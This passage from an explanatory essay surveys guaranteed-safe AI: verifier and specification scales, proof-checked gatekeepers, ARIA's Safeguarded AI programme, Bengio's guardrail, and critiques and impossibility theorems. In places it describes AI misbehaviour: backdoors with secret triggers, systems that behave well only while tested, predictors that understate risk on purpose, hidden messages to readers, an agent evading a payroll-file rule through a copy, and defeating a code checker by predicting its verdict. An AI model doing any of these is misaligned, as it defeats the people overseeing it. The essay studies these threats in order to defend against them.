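The authors place models that engineers write by hand, as they do for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5. Models that a language model writes as probabilistic programs might reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. One system can mix levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

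Verifiers have a longer scale:

| Level | Verifier |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Tests, which are improvised at level 1, standardised at level 2 and partly randomised at level 3 |
| 4–5 | Automated search for inputs that cause failures, which at level 5 also uses the system's internal states |
| 6–7 | Methods that would cover every input if they ran for ever. Level 7 also directs the search towards likely failures |
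| 8 | As level 7, with a known limit on how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | As level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Dalrymple and colleagues write that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. But their formal definition also allows asymptotic guarantees, which don't establish how far a finite computation has got. They consider level 9 sufficient for a formal proof, since people need to understand only the program that checks the proof.

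### Why more testing would not do

OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Tests can't rule out failures that nobody tried to provoke. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is below about three per million miles with 95% confidence, provided that later driving conditions resemble those of the test. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them, in which case the figure would no longer apply.

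Deliberately hidden failures are a harder problem. Someone with access to the training process can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only on a secret trigger, and use cryptography to make it very hard to detect without that trigger. A capable system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well until the tests end, so more tests of the same kind would not reveal the failure.

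A proof about a model covers every starting condition in the model, including very rare ones and those an adversary would pick. As with a shield, the proof holds whatever the AI intends, but it doesn't cover anything missing from the model. The remaining doubts are therefore about the model and the specification rather than the AI. Advocates count this as progress because outsiders can read and dispute a specification, which is hardly possible with billions of numerical weights. Rival companies or states could also check each other's certificates without trusting each other.

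The paper supports its case with the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, whereas modern theory has brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison makes the proposal look a little stronger than it is, because a capable AI could look for gaps in the theory meant to keep it safe, and a bridge cannot.

### Untrusted provers and a trusted checker

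Formal proofs about software have always been expensive because they take scarce specialist labour. The proposal depends on having AI do this work without trusting it, which is possible because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A computer may need years to find the two prime factors of a very large number, but anyone can confirm the answer with one multiplication. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check formal proofs. If the AI submits a faulty proof, by mistake or on purpose, the checker rejects it.

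They also describe how to train a prover that is unlikely to be dangerous itself. It would learn only from mathematics and computer science, interact only with a theorem-proving program, and know little about people or the outside world. Once good specifications and proof methods exist, developers could apply them to each new AI system at little extra cost, which would weaken the incentive to skip safety work.

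One objection is that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, which a formal model at least makes explicit. They add that an AI capable of the elaborate plans that people fear would have to predict the world reliably, so if such an AI is possible, an accurate enough model is possible too. But an AI pursuing one plan has to predict only what happens along the way, and it can correct its errors as it goes. A gatekeeper has to bound everything that might follow from any action it approves, using a model that people can audit, and the existence of such an AI would not by itself show that this is possible.

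### From audited model to deployment

The most detailed plan for a gatekeeper came from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds high-risk research. It put £59 million behind a programme called Safeguarded AI, whose first director was David Dalrymple. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding thesis, laid out the following workflow:

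1. Several copies of a frontier model, a general AI system at the leading edge, help experts write a mathematical model of the application, drawing on scientific papers and data. Another copy helps the people affected to agree on risks and benefits and turns the result into a quantitative specification. These copies stay at roughly human-level ability.
2. Every addition enters a shared archive as a small change, which human reviewers audit much as programmers review code.
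3. A process resembling reinforcement learning trains an autonomous system to be easy to verify as well as good at its task.
4. Another AI, possibly far beyond human ability, searches for a proof that the system is safe enough under every starting condition in the specification.
5. A formally verified checker examines the certificate. If it is valid, the operators deploy the system. If the proof fails, any counterexamples can go back into training.

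This design uses strongly superhuman AI only in steps whose results must pass the checker. The proof must show that, for every starting condition in a stated set, the probability of an unsafe course of events is at most p. This limit must hold even for the worst condition in the set, whereas a test estimates an average over the conditions that testers happened to sample.

Dalrymple gives a sample specification for harm. In slightly simplified notation, it requires

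P(for some person v: Harmed(v) with the AI in control, and not Harmed(v) if the AI does nothing) < 10⁻⁴.

Both halves of the condition use the same chance events. Suppose the AI controls a power grid, and a patient dies after a storm cuts off a hospital's power. The model replays the same storm with the AI inactive. The death counts only if the patient survives in the replay, and it then counts even if the AI's decision saved ten people elsewhere.

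A real specification would need to settle two issues with the sample. The formula depends only on whether at least one such person exists, so an event that harms one person counts as much as an event that harms a million. It also needs a stated period, because a risk of 1 in 10,000 per day adds up to about 3.6% over a year if the days are independent.

The thesis also considers shields as a way to build the verifier into training. The verifier would have to be differentiable, meaning that its output changes smoothly with the network's parameters, so that the training algorithm can calculate how to make the network safer. It would also have to be sound, meaning that it never approves an unsafe action, and fast enough to run in real time. Dalrymple wrote that this combination "may not be tractable for nontrivial world-models", though a breakthrough would be exciting. This doubt does not extend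 to the black-box Simplex method, also listed in the thesis, which only has to certify a way to recover before each action.

In a revised thesis later in 2024, Dalrymple left out the remark and gave shields a more modest job: removing from practice runs the actions that the verifier would reject, so that training wastes less time on them. Dalrymple also relaxed the standard for verifiers to level 7, where the assurance is asymptotic but includes an adversarial search for the worst case, and aimed for world models at levels 2 to 4.

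### Proofs that reach down to the hardware

A proof about a program's behavior holds only if the computer executes the program as written. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips those systems run on. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro proposed addressing this weakness with what they call provably compliant systems.

The proposal, as Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, starts with simple parts such as sensors, memory and processors. Each part comes with a proof, based on physics, that it meets its specification, and with a protocol that reveals failure or tampering. Engineers then combine the parts into larger systems and use the proofs for the parts to build proofs for the systems. A sensor, for example, could erase its private cryptographic keys as soon as anyone tampers with it. AI chips could work only in a permitted place or for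 a limited time, or include a switch that lets an authority turn them off remotely.

Compliant hardware could let engineers prove that every action passes through the shield, instead of assuming it. The most ambitious version, which would derive world models from the laws of physics, faces what Dalrymple and colleagues call immense computational complexity. The simplest applications look much more attainable because they need no model of society. Each proof would cover one device, showing for example that nobody can log into a machine without the right credentials or that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens.

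### Bengio's guardrail

Yoshua Bengio's version bounds the risk of each action when the AI proposes it, instead of proving something about the AI system as a whole. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, he describes ordinary tests as spot checks and sees a case-by-case estimate as the alternative. The guardrail resembles a probabilistic shield, but such a shield requires known probabilities for each action's outcomes. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask what can be guaranteed when nobody knows the true model.

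They compare the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. A vote could go wrong because the correct member may be in the minority. Taking the most pessimistic member's estimate would be safe but might block almost every action. They instead weight each theory's estimate of harm by the theory's plausibility. Let P(τ | D) be the probability of theory τ given the data D, and let h(τ) be the probability of harm that τ assigns to the proposed action. The guardrail selects the theory with the largest product P(τ | D) · h(τ) and uses that theory's h(τ) as its bound on the probability of harm.

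Suppose there are three theories:

| Theory | h | Weight with little data | Product | Weight with more data | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.006 | 0.980 | 0.0098 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.060 | 0.019 | 0.0038 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |

With little data, theory C has the largest product, so the bound is 0.90 and the guardrail blocks the action. As evidence for theory A accumulates, its product becomes the largest, the bound falls to 0.01, and the guardrail may allow the action.

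Let τ* be the true theory and τ̃ the selected one. Because τ̃ maximizes the product P(τ | D) · h(τ), P(τ* | D) · h(τ*) ≤ P(τ̃ | D) · h(τ̃). With enough independent data, the true theory has the largest weight, so P(τ̃ | D) ≤ P(τ* | D). Both can hold only if h(τ*) ≤ h(τ̃), so the true risk is no higher than the bound.

The argument works only after enough data, and the theorem gives no way to tell when that point has been reached. If theory C were true and early evidence happened to favour A, the guardrail would approve an action with a 90% chance of harm. The true theory must also be among the candidates from the start. For data that are not independent, Bengio and colleagues prove a bound that holds only with a certain probability, and raising that probability generally makes the bound looser. Their method does not require developers to write down a safety constraint, but it does need data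 about harm, and they leave how to produce those data to future work. They also observe that an agent might steer towards situations in which harm occurs but goes unrecorded.

By 2026 the work had turned to whether the predictor inside the guardrail is itself trustworthy. A predictor capable enough to judge a superhuman agent might have aims of its own and underestimate certain risks on purpose. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, present a formal argument that a suitable training method makes this unlikely. Their design, the Scientist AI, has two main features:

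- The training data separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so the predictor learns to explain what people write without imitating their goals.
- Training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its predictions, only for how well it accounts for a fixed set of data.

The guardrail blocks any action that would raise the odds of harm by more than a set factor compared with abstaining. Like Dalrymple's sample specification, it uses inaction as the baseline.

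The central theorem states that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of accuracy before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. For illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because the harms they consider would require many coordinated errors or very large ones, and that C is modest because nothing in training rewards such errors. The theorem assumes a limit on C, and both claims need testing. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), in which Bengio's non-profit announced the work, mentions proposed experiments to test them.

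The argument covers only hidden goals in the predictor. It leaves out honest mistakes, human misuse, inputs designed to fool the predictor, and agents built on top of it. These exclusions matter for a guardrail because a hostile agent would have every reason to design misleading inputs. The argument also measures safety against what the data support, which may differ from the truth. The paper specifies what the data-labelling step must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it.

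The result is therefore less like a proof-checked gatekeeper than the shared vocabulary suggests. The mathematics concerns how likely training is to go wrong, and no checker receives a proof that a particular action is safe. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Bengio in 2026, describes adding a predictor to existing agents as a stopgap until something better follows. *AI Safety* (2026) likewise treats the predictor as one part of a larger system that adds independent verification and operational controls.

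### What became of the bet

Dalrymple's founding thesis named three objections to gatekeepers and assigned one to each part of the ARIA programme. The tooling part would address the objection that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. The machine-learning part would address the objection that, even if safety can be specified, AI with safety proofs could never compete economically. The applications part would address the worry that nobody would use such AI even if it worked.

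In answer to the last objection, Dalrymple looked well beyond one programme and hoped for a global scientific consensus that frontier AI could run only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. For this to be attractive, the research had to take less than 15 years and gated AI had to deliver more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI. In a simple game-theoretic model supporting the plan, the prevailing estimates are 30 years and 3%, which leave the players in deadlock. If a successful programme shifted those estimates to 13 years and 6%, cooperation would become a rational choice, although each player would still need confidence that the others would join.

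In April 2025, nine British teams in the programme were starting work on applications (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). One of them interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes.

Late that year, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part shortly before it was due to choose a team. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency would probably have selected none of the applicants. Every frontier model of the previous year had exceeded expectations, and a dedicated team seemed much less valuable if general models would soon have the necessary skills. The £18 million for this part went to an open-source kit for writing models and checking proofs.

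ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of applications in cyber-physical systems, such as energy networks, and made cybersecurity the priority. The existing projects were to run to their scheduled end. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects worth £22 million, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In a further call on its funding page, ARIA asks for security software with machine-checked proofs. A separate team will try to break the software.

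In May 2026 the programme published a new thesis. Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would work on making society more resilient instead.

This history is weak evidence about technical feasibility because no experiment failed. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning work before anyone had tried to train the planned controller with verified safety bounds, and dropped the second phase before anyone could deploy one. Dalrymple's reason for cancelling reflected optimism that AI can do the formal work. But nobody succeeded either, so it is still unknown whether a gatekeeper could cover a complex physical system at a competitive cost.

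Ammann cautions that a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be tractable, and she suggests learned certificates as an alternative. The classic certificate is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like the energy of a swinging pendulum with friction. If it falls at every step, the system must settle down, and a checker can confirm this without predicting the system's path. People are unlikely to be able to write such a function by hand for a large system, but an AI might learn one.

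The evidence on timing and adoption is much stronger. ARIA said that rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The original plan depended on people using the most powerful systems mainly through gatekeepers. If people can get similar systems without a gatekeeper, gatekeepers protect only those who choose to use them. Faster progress in AI probably made proofs easier to produce, but it also left less time to agree on requiring them.

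With the turn to cybersecurity, most of the proofs protect software from attack by any AI system, including those whose owners accept no restraint, whereas a gatekeeper restrains only one system. There is a precedent in a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which formally verified components withstood sustained attack by expert testers on real machines, one of them a crewed helicopter.

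Gatekeepers for single applications need no international agreement. A grid operator could demand a certificate for its own controller, and Ammann still lists systems with a main controller, a monitor and a verified backup among possible later applications. Even then, she notes, the benefit depends on how aligned and reliable the AI doing the formal work is. A checker can reject a false proof from an untrustworthy AI, but it cannot detect a misleading model or specification drafted by the same AI. Human auditors would still have to check the models and specifications, which AI can produce far faster than anyone can read them.

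## The case that the guarantee misses the main dangers

Sceptics expect the trouble to start before there is a model to audit, because they doubt that anyone can describe an epidemic or a disinformation campaign well enough for a proof about the description to protect people from the real thing. They do accept that a shield can stop a cart at a wall and that a small program can check a long proof.

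*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) identifies an essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the two most substantive critiques, and answers both. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the framework paper, replied to the talk in a comment on Ammann's post.

### Dickson's argument

Dickson's first premise is that proofs apply to systems of symbols with fixed rules, and the physical world is not such a system. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers had formally verified that its onboard software would not fail because of bugs in its own code. The proof did not cover the landing, or even what would happen if a transistor in the computer broke. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so even perfect software verification would leave about four fifths of that risk.

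Ammann accepts that the guarantees concern a model, but points out that a cautious model can be true without being exact, like one that claims only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a backup when the two diverge. This answers the objection that models are imprecise, but somebody still has to show that the temperature does stay below 50 degrees, and the evidence for that comes from measurement and experience, as it does for a failure rate. The proof reduces the uncertainty to a list of explicit claims, which helps a great deal if the list is short.

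Dickson would find the programme more reasonable if it promised rough estimates of failure rates, but he takes it to promise a failure rate of zero. Ammann calls this a false choice because the framework also allows a proof that a probability is at most, say, 1%.

The second premise is that the worst threats are too complex to model. Tegmark and Omohundro had suggested DNA synthesis machines with a proof that they cannot produce anything dangerous. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would require simulating the virus and a human body together over years. In 2022, leading researchers in such simulation modeled one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) raises the same objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated* and says the proposal would require a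 thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Omohundro clarifies in a comment that he and Tegmark meant a biosafety board, not the machine, to decide which sequences are safe. The board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that nobody, including a hostile AI, can make the machine produce anything else. Ammann defends a more ambitious guarantee, that a virus cannot infect people. She argues that it is enough to pair each protein of the virus with each protein on the surface of human cells and model whether the pair could let the virus in. That requires modelling a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius instead of a body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and she concedes that it is too hard for current capabilities.

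Omohundro's version is more convincing because its proof does not involve biology. However, the board can list only what somebody has already judged safe, so new research has to wait for the board. Ammann's test, which checks whether a virus can enter a cell, covers only one route to harm. It would not detect another that Dickson mentions, in which someone uses gene-editing tools to insert a sequence directly into human cells.

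A model also needs data about a system's starting conditions, and Dickson's third premise is that nobody can collect enough. A team at Google spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain and ended up with 1.4 petabytes of data. Ammann replies that a proof can cover a range of starting conditions, so engineers need bounds on the important quantities rather than a complete measurement. That seems right for a power grid, but the range for a brain might have to be so wide that the verifier could approve almost nothing.

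The hardest case Dickson raises is misinformation. A chatbot's answer may end up in a speech, on social media or in a stranger's inbox, so the modeller would not know whose minds to model. Even a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context. Ammann does not contest this. She considers natural language too open for a formal specification of safety, and thinks the approach suits problems with settled science and no dominant chaotic dynamics, such as managing electrical grids or supply chains. It is much less suited to problems that depend on the choices of particular individuals.

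This is a large concession, because Ammann also expects capable systems to become unsafe to talk to, since they may learn to exploit human psychology. Her remedy is to require the AI to prove both that its answer meets the specification and that no other answer does. The AI can then send at most one bit, by answering or declining, which leaves almost no room for a hidden message. But few useful tasks have exactly one acceptable answer. Ammann allows a looser rule that caps the information in the AI's choice of answer, but nobody knows how much a person can read before a clever writer can manipulate them, and a safe cap depends on that amount.

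Dickson expects AI to help find proofs, but not to help with models and specifications soon enough, if at all. He argues that expert-level AI would add more experts to problems on which experts have already spent millions of hours, and that if the work needs a superintelligence, the help will come too late. Ammann expects AI assistants to speed up the modelling as well. AI has since become very good at finding proofs, as both expected. Their disagreement about modelling remains open, partly because ARIA dropped its planned second phase of work on physical systems.

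Dickson's last premise concerns the buyer's need to know that a machine is the one described in the proof. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet has no way to check this. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication on hardware that reveals tampering. Until such hardware is widely used, Dickson says, somebody has to inspect the machines.

He still expects formal verification to keep making cars, drones and software safer, but he denies that it will soon provide strong guarantees against the AI threats that worry people most.

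### Does a world model only move the problem?

Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing library with roughly a million users. He wants formal verification to be part of a portfolio of safety research, but he thinks its advocates claim too much.

He first argues that even a small model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools to analyse usefully. Ammann largely agrees, and so does Omohundro about current language models, which is why both apply the proof to something outside the network.

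Hatfield-Dodds mainly objects that using a world model, a specification and a verifier shifts the original problem without solving it. The developer still has to convince people that the model matches the world closely enough and that the verification is sound. He would rather see researchers do threat modelling directly, by listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen.

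Moving a problem can be worthwhile if the new problem is easier. For the cart, the shield replaces the question of what a neural network might do with the question of how far a cart rolls while it brakes, which is easier to answer. For an AI that plans research, the question about the world may be no easier than the question about the network. Hatfield-Dodds's objection is therefore strong for open-ended systems and weak for carts. Writing a specification also requires threat modelling, since the writer must first decide what to guard against. But expressing those threats in mathematics takes scarce expert time, and the benefit has to justify it.

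He also doubts that society could use AI only to write verified software instead of building generally capable systems. He argues that machine learning will outcompete conventional software at the tasks it does best, and that a tool becomes an agent once somebody repeatedly asks it for the best next action and carries out each answer. Omohundro treats this second point as a reason to secure the infrastructure that such agents could attack.

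In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds objected that advocates speak of closed, well-understood domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but of advanced AI in general when they argue that guarantees are necessary. He added that monitoring a system in operation would be pointless if its guarantee were real. That goes too far, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and monitoring is meant to detect signs that the model is wrong. His objection about domains is harder to answer. He also called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought it unfair to demand results within a year of the framework paper, but nobody has yet shown a gatekeeper working on a complex physical system.

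Omohundro thinks Hatfield-Dodds has the implication backwards. He claims that a complex system without a proof is very likely unsafe, because powerful AI will find and exploit every flaw, not that proofs make safety easy. He points out that engineers already handle a complicated world by designing things simple enough to analyse. Chip designers, for example, follow rules that give strong assurance that a chip will behave as intended. He wants people to design systems for verification from the start. He also wants them to go beyond ordinary practice by stating what an attacker can do, including physical tampering, and proving the design secure against every attacker with those abilities.

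Existing design rules would not protect against an adversarial AI, because they assume a designer who wants the product to work. An AI that wanted a bridge to collapse could search for a design that satisfies every rule in the engineer's handbook and collapses anyway. A proof that the design follows the handbook would be correct, but it would not show that the bridge is safe. Omohundro's argument gives a good reason to want proofs that hold against adversaries, and such proofs may be practical for software and single devices. But the argument does not show that anyone can produce them for a city or an economy, which is what Hatfield-Dodds doubts.

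### Rice's theorem and the shield

Other sceptics argue that the guarantee is impossible in principle. They start from Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem applies to any property that concerns what programs do, rather than how their code is written, and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property.

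Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, uses the example of a forbidden action, opening a safe. Suppose a tester could always tell whether a program will ever open the safe. For any program M and any input, we could write a new program that simulates M on that input and opens the safe only if M finishes. The new program is safe exactly when M runs for ever, so the tester could determine whether any program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this, since a program could run the algorithm on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts.

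If a program is unsafe, anyone can confirm it by running the program until the safe opens, but no general method can confirm that a program will never open the safe. One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a short program that tests the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The safe will stay shut only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been unable to settle since the eighteenth century.

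The theorem does not apply to a shield, because a shield checks actions rather than programs. It checks only whether an action keeps the system in the winning region, and an algorithm can always compute that region for a finite model. On a 10-unit track, for example, the cart has four speeds and 11 distances, so the model has 44 states, not counting crashes.

Now suppose a version of the Goldbach program drives the cart. The program keeps the cart at rest and tests one even number per step. If it ever finds a counterexample, it accelerates the cart at every step from then on. Nobody knows whether this policy would crash an unshielded cart. The shield works without an answer, because it only checks whether the cart could still stop after each requested move.

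### What the newer theorems rule out

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider an AI system that may either answer a question or abstain. They define three properties:

- The system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. It may abstain as often as it likes.
- A group of people trusts the system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
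- The system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system that is accurate and trusted can also reason at human level. In the simplest case, the task is to decide whether a program always stops. They write a program that queries the AI about that same program. If the AI outputs "it always stops", the program runs forever, and otherwise it stops at once. An accurate AI can never give that answer, because doing so would make the answer false. The program therefore stops, and anyone who trusts the AI can prove this in a few lines, but the AI has to abstain.

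The result rules out having all three properties at once in the worst case. The people outperform the AI only because they assume it is accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that human reasoning is superior in general. They also prove a similar result for whether a program ever enters a harmful state. Time limits don't remove the problem. For every limit T, there is a program with a short proof that it will not stop within T steps, but the AI cannot say so without running for nearly T steps itself.

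When a gatekeeper abstains, it blocks the action. The theorem therefore implies that a sound gatekeeper will sometimes block an action that people could prove safe, but not that it will ever approve a dangerous one.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, reaches a broader conclusion. He defines an alignment property as a set of acceptable input-output behaviours that includes some possible behaviours and excludes others. His first theorem states that no procedure for certifying the safety of highly general AI systems can avoid all errors, recognise every safe system and finish in a feasible time, all at once. For unlimited domains, this follows from Rice's theorem. He accepts that exhaustive search can determine whether one fixed finite system is safe, though it may take infeasibly long, and he proves that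 no single algorithm can do so for all possible finite systems.

A gatekeeper that rejects whatever it cannot prove safe gives up completeness, so this theorem does not apply to it. Gumbau Mezquita himself lists shielding and proof-carrying code, in which every program comes with a proof, among the ways to contain an AI, and says they sacrifice generality or speed.

His second main theorem concerns systems that rewrite themselves. It assumes an update rule that turns each program into a successor and makes at least one safe program unsafe. Under some further technical conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next update will change it from safe to unsafe or vice versa. He infers that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

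That inference is too strong. The theorem rules out any single method that works for every program, but particular programs may still come with proofs. It also does not apply to an update rule that keeps every safe program safe. For instance, a shield stays valid however often the policy behind it rewrites itself, as long as the policy cannot rewrite the shield. Gumbau Mezquita concedes a similar point, that the theorem no longer applies if a designer allows only a small, fixed set of changes.

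### Where the impossibility results matter

The results matter most when a gatekeeper has to judge arbitrary code written by a capable and possibly hostile AI. Pérez-Acle describes what a gatekeeper can still achieve in that case. Let O be the programs it must admit, A the programs it does admit, and P all safe programs. The gatekeeper needs O ⊆ A ⊆ P, so it may reject any safe program outside O. The eBPF verifier works this way when it screens small programs before an operating system's kernel runs them, admitting only those it can prove safe.

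Some safe programs will always be missing from A. If the gatekeeper's checker is n bits long, there is a safe program of about n bits that it can never approve. This program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. Any such certificate would therefore be false, so a sound checker never issues one. The program never opens the safe, which makes it safe even though the checker can't approve it.

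Pérez-Acle also measured how often this problem arises by chance. In 2.2 million random short programs, about 1.6% were unsafe, and 128 steps were enough to expose every unsafe program whose status he could establish. He then tested eight gatekeepers, each against a program written to defeat it by computing its verdict and doing the opposite within a time limit. Only the gatekeeper that ran the program for the whole time limit was always right, and the other seven were wrong every time. Random programs are weak evidence about the code that people or AI systems write, but the results suggest that the obstacle rarely arises by accident and is easy to create on purpose. A capable AI that wanted to get past a fast, imperfect code checker could use the same method.

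Shields face the same obstacle if one of the available actions is "run this program". The environment model would have to predict what the program does in order to predict the next state. The designer can assume that the program will do anything its permissions allow, or make the shield intercept each of the program's actions as it runs. Both options avoid Rice's theorem, but the first may forbid nearly all useful code, and the second works only if the program cannot bypass the shield.

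### The questions that divide the three positions

None of these theorems decides between shields, gatekeepers and scepticism. The answer depends on matters of fact:

- **How much of the danger lies in domains that people understand well?** Those who build shields for such domains need not claim that it is most of it. Ammann thinks that securing software, power grids and water supplies would make rogue people and AI systems much less dangerous, whereas Dickson expects the gravest threats to involve human bodies and minds that nobody can model.
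- **Can people write the harms they fear as a specification?** "Do not hit the wall" is easy to formalise, and "do not mislead anyone" may be impossible.
- **Is there a model loose enough to be true and tight enough to approve useful actions?** Engineers have such models for aircraft near the ground. Ammann expects AI to help extend them to more complex systems, and Hatfield-Dodds finds the idea laughable.
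- **Can the work keep up?** Algorithms have to solve the models, and people have to audit them, at a cost that developers will accept and before the next generation of AI arrives.
- **Does every action that matters pass through the check?** A flight computer has a few known outputs. An AI that writes code, uses the internet and talks to people has many, and some of them may be ones that its developers have not thought of.

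## Can the harms that matter be written as a specification?

A specification can fail because people have no way to state a requirement formally, or because they state it exactly and later find that the statement differs from what they meant. Verification does not reveal the second problem, because it only compares the system with the formula. Checking the formula against people's needs is a separate task called validation. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) describe validation as inherently human work. They cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who traces virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements rather than to mistakes in implementing them.

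### A payroll file and a piece of advice

Suppose an office agent must never write to the payroll file. If w means "the agent writes to the payroll file", the rule is G(¬w), which means that w is never true. The operating system can tell whether w would be true from the file name and the requested operation, before carrying out the operation. Collisions are similar, since positions and speeds determine whether one has occurred.

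"Never give harmful advice" has the same form, G(¬h), but nobody can determine h from the advice alone. "Stop taking the tablets" may save one patient and kill another. Dalrymple and colleagues use harmful advice as an example of a hard case, and conclude that a robust definition would need a very detailed world model. The model would have to cover who reads the answer, whether they act on it and what happens next. Developers could instead forbid advice that the AI believes is harmful, but they would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. Even perfect foresight would leave some cases unresolved, because people disagree about what counts as harm.

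The payroll rule is easy to state, but it covers only one file, and the owner wanted salaries to be correct. Without violating G(¬w), the agent could copy the file, raise a salary in the copy and set the payment program to read the copy.

### A scale of specifications

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety each kind would give if it worked:

| Level | Specification |
|---|---|
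| 0 | None |
| 1 | A pool of human judges evaluates the system |
| 2 | Rules in natural language, which a black-box AI interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise |
| 4 | A logical formula whose basic terms include neural networks that have learned human concepts |
| 5 | Formal parts that an AI writes and people audit in full |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties, which take great effort to express |
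| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want in every context |

The cart, the water tank and the traffic light all have level 3 specifications. The written constitution that Anthropic uses to train its language models is closest to level 2. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, point out that principles in such a document may conflict and that nobody can prove a model complies with any of them. Dalrymple's sample specification for harm, with its term Harmed(v), could be at level 4 or level 6, depending on whether a network learns who counts as harmed or a person writes the definition.

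### Ways round the hard definitions

One option is to specify the whole system rather than its parts. A rule about the distance between a car and any person is simple to write, whereas nobody can formally define recognising a pedestrian in a camera image. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving a self-driving car a "rulebook", a set of rules with priorities, and a smaller core specification that it must still meet in situations outside its model. The car may still fail to see the pedestrian, but the rule at least describes the harm that matters. This approach doesn't help with a chatbot, because the harm happens in its readers' lives and the whole system would have to include them.

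Designers can also pick a conservative rule, one that ensures safety but also forbids some safe behavior. Some researchers have proposed, for example, that an AI should have no incentive to influence the outside world. Such a rule may exclude most of the work people want from the AI, and an overly strict rule may be impossible for any controller to meet. A conservative rule also assumes that the system has a safe default. The cart can brake, but a medical chatbot may harm someone with chest pain by declining to answer. Dalrymple's sample specification avoids this problem only by defining harm relative to inaction, so it never counts harm caused by not answering.

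Rules on narrow interfaces, such as "no session opens without valid credentials", look much more promising. This rule doesn't quite capture what the owner wants, since a thief with a stolen password can log in without violating it, but the gap is small and well known.

Banning a DNA synthesiser from making certain pathogens requires little more than a list, but a buyer could still order a pathogen that isn't on it, or order harmless fragments and join them later. Dalrymple and colleagues give a more ambitious example, in which the machine must reject every sequence that someone could use to produce a substance harmful to health. This rule covers both cases, but it needs a world model that includes how molecular structure relates to disease.

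### Learned definitions and strong optimisers

Where nobody can write a definition of a harm, a network can learn one from examples. The formula G(¬h) stays the same, and a classifier decides when h is true. In the experiments in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026), language models were very good at labelling single propositions but worse at judging patterns over time. The paper presented seven such patterns in informal English, in precise English, and in precise English with the formula attached, and no version reliably improved accuracy. It therefore makes sense to have the model label each step and an automaton check the order of events.

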